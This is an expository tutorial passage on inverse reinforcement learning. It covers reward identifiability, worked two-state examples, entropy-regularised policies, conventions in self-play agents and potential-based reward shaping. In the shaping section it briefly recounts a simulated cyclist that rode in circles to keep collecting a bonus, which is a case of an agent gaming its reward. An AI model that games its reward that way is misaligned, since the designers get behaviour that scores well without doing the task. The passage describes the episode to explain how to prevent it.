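# When a reward function can be identified from behaviour, and when demonstrations are needed in addition to a reward

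## What does it mean to identify a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or to each action taken in a state, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. This works well in chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that programs using only this rule learned, by playing against themselves, to beat the best human players and the best earlier chess programs.

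Most tasks have no such scoreboard. It is hard to say what score a robot should get for a half-clean table or slightly dry scrambled eggs. People who can't write down a scoring rule can often still do the task while a machine records them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain these recordings. Researchers call each recording a demonstration and the person or system in it the expert.

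Even an endless, flawless recording of an expert's behaviour usually would not determine which reward function the expert has. The theory of identification describes how much ambiguity would remain and what would resolve it.

### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, and the expert picks an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The states, the actions and these transition probabilities make up the environment. The reward R(s, a) is the number the expert receives for taking action a in state s. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the next state as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that including the next state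 adds nothing as long as the environment stays fixed, because the reward can be averaged over the possible next states.

Two more ingredients complete the description. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows the policy:

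Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Without the superscript, V(s) stands for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is what the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

An agent does best in a state by taking the action with the highest Q, so V(s) = max Q(s, a) over the actions a. Combining this with the formula for Q gives the Bellman equation, which has V on both sides and exactly one solution. The solution is unique because applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so repeating this makes all guesses converge to the same function. The reward function, the environment and the discount factor therefore determine V and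 Q.

### Two states and two buttons

A small example is enough for most of what follows. It has two states, A and B, two buttons, and a discount factor of 0.5. Only one of the four combinations of state and button gives any reward.

| State | Button | Next state | Reward R | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | B | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | A | 0 | 0.5 |

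We can calculate the last column as follows. An agent that stays in B collects a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 after discounting. No other sequence of rewards in this world is worth more, so V(B) = 2. From A, every button gives a reward of 0 on the first press, and the best outcome is to be in B one step later. This is worth 0.5 × 2, so V(A) = 1.

In A, the action values are Q(A, 1) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for staying and Q(A, 2) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for moving to B. In B, they are Q(B, 1) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for staying and Q(B, 2) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for leaving. The optimal policy is therefore to press button 2 in A and button 1 in B.

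Pressing button 2 in A gives no immediate reward, so its value of 1 comes entirely from later rewards. An observer sees that the agent prefers button 2 in A, but this preference reflects Q, which combines immediate and future reward. Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

### Finding a policy, copying a policy, inferring a reward

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function. In the example, the algorithm receives the payments, either as a table or one at a time as it tries the buttons, and returns "button 2 in A, button 1 in B".

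Imitation learning produces a policy from demonstrations. Given a recording of states and the expert's actions (A, button 2; B, button 1; B, button 1; and so on), it learns to act the same way. In its simplest form, it predicts the expert's action from the state. It doesn't assume that the expert acts well or even wants anything.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the task as inferring a reward function R from a policy computed from R. In the example, the algorithm receives the recording and the table without its reward column, and has to fill that column in.

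Imitation already gives the expert's policy, and the usual reason for also finding the rewards behind it is that the environment may change. Suppose someone rewires A so that button 1 now leads to B and button 2 stays in A. The copied policy keeps pressing button 2, so it stays in A forever and earns nothing. An agent that has the reward column can recompute its Q-values and press button 1. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over.

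Economists want to infer preferences, not just habits, for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone offered little basis for predicting the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast depends on the inferred preferences being right, so it matters whether the data can uniquely determine them.

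Unlike imitation, IRL also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward function turns into actions. In the simplest model, the expert always takes an action with the highest Q. In another common model, the expert is soft-optimal, which means it takes every action with some probability but favours the better ones. Rawat and Rust write the model as a function f that turns a reward function, a discount factor and an environment into a policy. Whether the reward function can be identified then depends on whether f can be inverted. If two reward functions produce the same policy, no amount of observing that policy will tell them apart.

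### Identifiable and partially identifiable rewards

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to changes the analyst considers harmless. The usual harmless change is adding a constant. If every payment in the example rises by 3, every Q-value rises by 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, so the ranking of the buttons and the behaviour stay the same. A reward function is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to one.

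An observer might know for certain that the expert presses button 2 in A and button 1 in B, and assume that the expert always picks a best action. A reward of 1 for staying in B explains this behaviour. So does a reward of 10, which differs only in scale. A third reward function gives 1 for staying in B and another 1 for pressing button 2 in A, so the expert values the move to B as well as being there. Under this function, V(A) and V(B) are both 2 and either wrong button has a Q-value of 1, so the expert's presses are again the best ones. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because then every press is equally good.

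The recording still rules out some reward functions. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 otherwise would keep an optimal expert in A, but this expert left. Many other reward functions are consistent with the recording, so the reward is partially identifiable.

Cao and colleagues separate estimation from identification. The policy can be estimated by counting how often the expert was in state s and the share of those visits in which it took action a. As the record grows, that share converges to π(a | s), provided the expert keeps returning to every state. A similar count gives the transition probabilities. Even if the record were long enough to give both exactly, it would not determine the reward function. More data of the same kind helps when a recording is short or noisy, but choosing between reward functions that all predict the same policy requires a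 different kind of observation or a further assumption.

The condition about returning to every state matters. In the example, an expert that starts in A and always takes the best action leaves A after one press and never returns. It never presses button 1 in A or button 2 in B, so the recording doesn't show what those buttons do. Theorists mostly avoid this problem by treating the environment as known or by assuming that the expert occasionally presses every button.

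An early attempt to infer what real people optimise ran into the identification problem. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what human operators are trying to achieve when they steer a displayed error back towards zero. They took published mathematical models of operators, treated each model as the operator's exact policy, and calculated backwards to the criterion it would optimise. Assuming the policy was known meant they didn't have to estimate it, but there were still fewer equations than unknown weights. To get an answer, they fixed the weight on control effort at 1 and set the weights on products of different variables to zero.

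For some operators the remaining weights came out negative, as if those people preferred larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler doubted this and suspected their own assumptions instead. They noted that someone who minimises the absolute size of the error could appear irrational under a method that assumes squared errors. They often had only one subject per condition, so the estimates themselves are weak evidence. Even so, a wrong behavioural model or a normalisation chosen for convenience can produce a definite but false answer to a question that the data alone would leave open.

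### Where the problem came from

The question is older than machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, looked for the criterion or criteria that lead to it, and solved a few simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance criteria under which a given controller is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Economists came to the question through structural econometrics, which estimates the preferences behind people's choices instead of only summarising the choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust's algorithm tries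 different values for the unknown parameters, solves the Bellman equation for each, and keeps the values that best fit Zurcher's decisions. In machine learning the problem dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing even then that it has no unique solution. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. They wanted to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising, and to build agents that acquire an expert's skill.

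How precisely a reward function must be identified depends on the motive for inferring it. A biologist who wants to know what reward a foraging bee is pursuing has failed if the inferred reward is wrong, even if it predicts the bee's flights well. An engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert in the same environment can use any candidate reward that yields the same behaviour. If the machine has to work in a different environment, the engineer needs to know which differences between the candidates affect its behaviour there.

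## Does a reward function determine how an expert behaves?

Inferring a reward from behaviour is the reverse of predicting behaviour from a reward, so it helps to know how well that prediction works. An observer who knows the expert's reward function exactly can calculate the value of every state and action, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. The observer may still not be able to predict which action the expert will take, since two actions can have the same value.

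### Ties between optimal policies

Suppose a courier must reach the opposite corner of a city block and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. Going north then east takes two steps, as does going east then north. With a discount factor of 0.5, both first steps have a Q-value of 0.5. It is optimal to always start north, always start east, or choose between them with any probability, so infinitely many optimal policies share the same values.

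If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the same can be true when the reward varies. In the two-button example, suppose the reward is 1 for moving from A to B, −1 for staying in B, −2 for moving back to A, and 0 for staying in A. An agent that moves to B gains 1. It then loses 1 at every later step if it stays there, or 2 at the next step if it goes straight back. Discounted to when the agent leaves A, either loss is worth −1, so every trip totals zero, the same as never leaving A. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward function trivial if all policies earn the same under it, and note that some trivial functions are not constant.

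Rawat and Rust treat ties as exceptions, because "generically" only one action is best in each state. For example, a bonus of 0.001 for starting north would break the tie between the courier's routes. But designers tend to use round numbers and to reward only the final outcome, which makes ties common. If a win at chess counts 1 however long it takes, every move that keeps a forced win is equally good.

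### What else the prediction needs

Even without ties, the reward function alone doesn't determine behaviour, which also depends on the discount factor, among other things. Suppose staying in A pays 0.4 and staying in B still pays 1. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying in A forever is worth 0.8 and moving to B is worth 1, so the agent moves. At 0.3, staying in A is worth about 0.57 and moving about 0.43, so the agent stays.

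An expert's behaviour also depends on their beliefs about the environment. An expert who wants to reach B but thinks the buttons in A are swapped will press button 1 and stay in A.

The reward function also doesn't determine how random the expert's behaviour is. The usual model of a soft-optimal expert makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In state A of the original example, the Q-values are 0.5 and 1, so an expert with β = 1 presses button 2 about 62% of the time, and one with β = 10 does so more than 99% of the time.

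Finally, the observer needs a rule for how the expert breaks ties. Skalse and Abate want exactly one policy for each reward function, so they assume that an optimal expert chooses among the best actions with equal probability. The courier would then start north half the time. The courier's pay doesn't imply this, since a courier who always starts north does just as well.

### Making the policy unique with an entropy bonus

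Another way to remove ties is to change what the agent maximises. The entropy of a policy in a state, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how random the choice is. It is 0 when one action is certain and about 0.69 for a fair choice between two. Suppose the agent receives α times this entropy at every step, on top of its reward. In each state it then picks probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) Q(a) + α H(p),

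where Q now includes future bonuses. For the courier, the first term is the same for every mixture of north and east, so entropy decides and the fair coin wins. In general, the first term is linear in the probabilities and entropy is strictly concave, so the sum has exactly one maximum:

p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α).

The corresponding Bellman equation, V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), also has one solution, so each reward function leads to one policy if α, the discount factor and the environment are fixed.

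This uniqueness comes from the bonus. Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues used it to keep a learning agent trying every action. That is a good engineering reason to include the bonus, but it is little evidence of how couriers behave. The bonus can also have side effects. An agent with no other reward would favour states that offer more actions, because it can collect more entropy there.

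A different bonus would give a different unique policy. Suppose the bonus is replaced by a penalty, with weight λ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from some default policy τ. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a single choice, the best policy is then p(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). If the default policy starts north 90% of the time, the courier does too. Someone has to choose the default, and past human behaviour is an obvious candidate.

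### Two drivers who must pick the same side

Ties are harmless for a single agent, because it earns the same however it breaks them. They matter when two agents have to break a tie in the same way. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps left or right without knowing what the other will do. Both receive the same score.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
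|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

If both keep left, neither can gain by switching alone, and the same is true if both keep right. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium. Either habit would also be a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem.

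Suppose two companies each train a driver by self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. One company's driver learns to keep left and the other's learns to keep right. Each driver scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 together. Neither company has made a mistake about the reward function, and more self-play wouldn't help.

An entropy bonus doesn't help much either. If its weight α is 0.5 or more, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to toss a fair coin, which earns 0.5 on average. With a smaller weight, there is again an equilibrium for each convention. At α = 0.2, the drivers can settle on left about 99% of the time or right about 99% of the time.

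A single observation of how people drive would solve the newcomer's problem by showing which equilibrium the others are in, though it would add no information about the reward. Someone inferring rewards from behaviour could easily confuse the equilibrium with the reward. A driver who always keeps left might like the left side, or might only want to avoid crashes among people who keep left. Both explanations fit the driver's behaviour perfectly until the driver goes to a country where people keep right.

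Self-play avoids this problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. In these games, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. An agent that expects 3 points in the competitive game gets 7 when its opponent blunders, while an agent that expects 8 in the cooperative game gets 1 when its partner blunders.

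### Separate training runs do settle on different conventions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents on a richer driving game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent earned less when moved into a group that drove on the other side. In another game, a speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using 20 meaningless symbols. That allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages, and speakers and listeners from separate runs couldn't communicate.

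The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took this to mean "play your second card".

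In the game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must coordinate through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a purely competitive two-player version, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a correction for luck.

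With seven players, an equal share would be 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of a DORA from another training run scored 7.5%, or 3.2% with the two runs swapped. A lone DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, while a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA is clearly not a weak player, so it most likely scored below an equal share because it had learned to play well in a style that agents from outside its training run don't share.

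### Using recordings of people to choose the convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the self-play objective and added a term that rewards matching a few observed actions. In the driving game, 20 observed actions, two for each agent, were enough to lead training reliably to the group's side of the road. Imitating those 20 actions without self-play didn't produce a competent driver. The agent could learn to drive from the reward and the simulator, and needed the observed actions only to choose a side.

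Recordings can also lead agents to a better equilibrium than they would find on their own. In a hunting game, two agents could each gather plants for a reward of 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Self-play never produced joint hunting, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Training with a moderate number of observations from a pair of hunters often produced it. All the partners in these experiments were programs that had already settled into an equilibrium, and they are easier to deal with than people.

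Carroll and colleagues tested how well agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by two people, trained a model to imitate the players, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to cook alongside that model. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or in a population of other agents (p < 0.01). Their scores were clearly higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative's in the other two.

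In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. Its advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt. They thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that the agent did better simply because the erratic human model exposed it to more situations.

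In Diplomacy, the remedy was to penalise departures from a default policy, as in the courier example. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a policy that imitates human games as the default and trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play under this penalty. Diplodocus modelled the other players as staying fairly close to human play, while its own policy could depart further from it.

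They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. A simpler agent, trained to do well against imitations of human players, averaged 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't clearly separate that agent from Diplodocus, but both did much better than DORA. Starting from human play and then switching to ordinary self-play wasn't enough to match Diplodocus. In a separate test among programs, an agent trained that way scored 15%, against 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus.

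### Coordinating without recordings of people

Collecting human games is slow and expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. They call the goal zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner at the first meeting.

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, a training method that stops agents from relying on distinctions that a stranger couldn't reproduce. For example, two strangers might each have to pull one of ten levers, scoring only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger will probably have settled on another. Other-play trains an agent with a copy of itself for which the nine identical levers are randomly relabelled. A plan to pull any particular one of them then succeeds only one time in nine, so the agent learns to pull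 the lever worth 0.9.

In Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable, other-play raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agents predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Hu and colleagues mention that an earlier hand-coded bot had averaged about 15 with people, so their agent outscored the self-play agent by much more than it outscored the hand-coded bot.

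Other-play can't solve the driving game, though. Swapping left and right leaves that game unchanged, so every policy averages 0.5 with a randomly relabelled partner. Other-play needs an option that differs from the others, like the tenth lever.

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. Later methods relax its requirements. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) did without the list by training a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one at the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method, but their agents never scored more than about 2.5 when paired across separate runs. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results, including with a bot that imitates human play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn symmetries,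 including some that go beyond relabelling. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. They report that these agents coordinate better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with methods that only avoid arbitrary choices.

In Overcooked, the main approach has been to train an agent with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that produces partners with incompatible habits and trains an agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people paired with an expert human averaged 3.25, and CoMeDi was the only method in the study to beat that (p = 0.045).

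Carroll and colleagues speculated in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this is only partly true. In a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play on varied maps coped well with new maps but still formed private conventions. With new partners on new maps, they scored about half as much as agents trained on varied maps with varied partners.

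Zhang and colleagues then trained an Overcooked agent with varied partners in varied kitchens, without any recordings of human play. Seventy-three people played with it and with five rival agents in two kitchens where it had never trained. It earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. This is strong evidence that such recordings aren't always necessary. None of the rivals had trained with a model of human play, though, so the result doesn't show that recordings are useless.

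Partners generated from the reward function also fail to represent people who want something the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. Every partner trained on the game's reward makes onion soup, though in different styles. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners ruins it by adding onions. The partners varied only in how they maximised the score, so the agent had never worked with someone who preferred another dish.

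Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start, and researchers can describe these to an agent. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) described human players' conventions to language models that write programs. The resulting players did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot called Will-Hanabi. Using them to guide self-play then gave the highest scores yet with both Will-Hanabi and the test partners from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). These test partners are programs that imitate people, trained on a large collection of human games, so it remains unknown how well the agents would do with people who adapt, forget a convention or make up a new one.

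## Which reward functions would make an observed expert optimal?

Suppose an observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the expert's exact policy, and assumes the policy is optimal. Many reward functions will still fit, as the two-button example showed. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for whether a given reward function fits. The test is a list of linear inequalities, so standard software can check a reward function or search for one that passes.

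### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell's theorem covers rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let Pπ be the table whose rows give the probabilities of each next state when the agent follows the expert's policy π. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so the expert's values satisfy

V = R + γPπV, and therefore V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R,

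where I is the identity matrix.

Now suppose the expert takes some other action a once and then returns to its usual policy. The immediate reward stays the same, because it depends only on the state. Only the next state can change, so the deviation pays only if it leads to a higher V on average. If no such deviation pays in any state, V satisfies the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the expert's policy must be optimal. If some deviation does pay, the policy clearly isn't optimal. With Pa as the transition table for action a, the policy is therefore optimal exactly when

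(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, in every state.

The observer knows everything here except R.

In the two-button example, the expert presses button 2 in A and button 1 in B. Once in B, it stays there, so V(B) = 2R(B). From A it collects R(A) and then moves to B, so V(A) = R(A) + R(B). In both states the expert's button leads to B and the other button leads to A, so both inequalities are equivalent to V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

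On a graph with R(A) and R(B) as its axes, the candidates fill a half-plane. The constant rewards, including zero, lie on its edge. All the other candidates are versions of "0 in A, 1 in B" with a different scale and an added constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that such changes never affect which policies are optimal, in any environment. So in this tiny world the observer can't tell whether the expert prefers B or is indifferent, but learns everything else about the reward that affects which policies are optimal.

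With three states, the observer can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, but the inequalities usually leave a range of possible values for the middle one.

The zero reward is the standard example of a degenerate solution, one that fits the behaviour without explaining it. Amin and Singh note that no amount of observation can rule it out, even across many environments, so they require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true one isn't constant.

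### Every policy is optimal under some reward

The ambiguity is worse when rewards can depend on the action. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that every policy is optimal under some reward function. One such function gives a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 to every other action. The policy's total reward is then 0, the maximum possible because no reward is positive. If the policy always takes the same action in each state, it is also the only optimal one.

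This means behaviour alone can't refute the assumption that an expert is optimal. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be playing optimally under a reward function that rewards losing.

The assumption becomes testable only if the observer restricts the possible rewards. Suppose the expert in the two-button world presses button 2 in both states, so that it switches between A and B forever. If the reward depends only on the state, leaving A is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A), and leaving B is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B). The two values must then be equal, which is possible only if R(A) = R(B), so the expert can be optimal only if it is indifferent between the two states.

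Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, similarly find that when the reward must be a weighted sum of given features, the zero reward may be the only one consistent with the expert's behaviour, depending on the features. This result probably means that the features are wrong or the expert isn't optimal.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Researchers studied these changes because designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster. The added rewards can lead to unwanted behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres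 in radius, collecting the bonus on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Riding towards the goal then earns a bonus and riding away costs something. Over any path the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

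The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q. After rearranging, Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the new reward, so it must be the new Q. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

In the two-button example, suppose Φ is 1 in A and 2 in B, the same as the original values.

| State | Button | Original reward | Added | Shaped reward |
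|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (stay) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A | 2 (move) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 (stay) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 2 (move) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The original expert and the expert with the shaped reward behave identically. The original is rewarded for being in B, while the other gets nothing for being in B and is only penalised for two particular mistakes.

Two earlier examples are also cases of potential shaping. Adding a constant to every reward is shaping with the same potential in every state. Shaping the zero reward with a potential of 0 in A and 2 in B gives the reward function under which every trip between A and B totalled zero.

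Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping is the only addition to the reward that is always safe. For any other addition, there is some environment and original reward for which it makes a bad policy optimal. The only other safe change is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. The result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the task, so a change must be safe for every environment and original reward.

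An observer who watches one expert in one known environment faces more ambiguity than this. For instance, lowering the reward for leaving B from 0 to −100 changes nothing here because the expert never leaves B, even though the change is neither shaping nor rescaling. It could matter a lot in an environment where the expert had to leave B.

### The exact set for a fixed environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the complete answer for a fixed environment. Their theorem says that a new reward R′ has the same optimal actions as the original exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that

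R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the originally optimal actions and for no others. (If R′ depends on the next state, its average goes here.) Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) equals the largest value of the left-hand side. That makes the condition the Bellman equation for R′, so Ψ is the new value function and the actions with equality are the new optimal actions.

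The theorem assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be strictly worse than the ones it does. In the state-only example, this changes the condition R(B) ≥ R(A) to R(B) > R(A), which rules out constant rewards. Without the assumption, an unused action could be just as good as the one the expert takes, and the zero reward would be possible again.

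Real experts often violate the assumption that they take every optimal action some of the time. A courier who could do equally well by going north or east first might always go north out of habit, and the observer would wrongly conclude that going east is worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues regard this error as mild if the aim is only to find a good policy, because a courier who always goes north still does as well as possible.

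Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates every candidate. They state it for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and the discounted version is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − c(s, a).

V(s) can be any number. The cost c(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. Applying potential shaping to a zero reward gives the V terms, so the costs are the extra freedom that comes from fixing the environment. If the expert takes every optimal action, the costs of the actions it doesn't take must be positive.

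The two-button example has four rewards, and the formula has four free numbers: two values and two costs. With values of 1 and 2, and costs of 0.5 for staying in A and 1.5 for leaving B, the formula gives the original reward. From the demonstration, the observer learns only that the two costs aren't negative.

Even more reward functions fit a recording of an expert that starts in B and stays there, because it never shows the expert in A. The reward for staying in A could then be 100 per step, provided that the reward for leaving B is −98 or lower. At −98, the total for leaving would be −98 + 0.5 × 200 = 2, no better than staying in B.

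### Picking one reward by a rule

Most early methods add a rule for choosing one candidate. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes the two rules that Ng and Russell combined. The first maximises the margin, which is the gap in Q between the expert's action and the next best action, within a limit on the size of the rewards. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most of them to zero.

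In the state-only example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the gaps in the two states add up to R(B) − R(A). The margin rule therefore gives −1 in A and 1 in B, which is equivalent to 0 and 1. The penalty has no effect if its weight is below 1, but above 1 the best reward is zero in both states, so the weight has to be chosen carefully.

If rewards can depend on the button, the gaps add up to 2R(B, 1) − R(A, 1) − R(B, 2). This sum doesn't include the reward for moving from A to B, so the margin rule doesn't determine that reward. The software will still return a value for it, but that value will have nothing to do with the expert.

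Preferring a large margin means assuming that mistakes greatly reduce the expert's reward. If the courier only slightly prefers going north, the rule will overstate that preference. Preferring sparse rewards means assuming that the expert cares about only a few states. That seems reasonable for someone trying to reach a destination, but not for a driver who cares about speed, comfort and distance the whole way.

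*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) suggests choosing the reward under which the expert most outperforms a poor policy, such as acting at random. This excludes constant rewards, under which all policies do equally well. The method assumes that acting at random would be very bad by the expert's standards.

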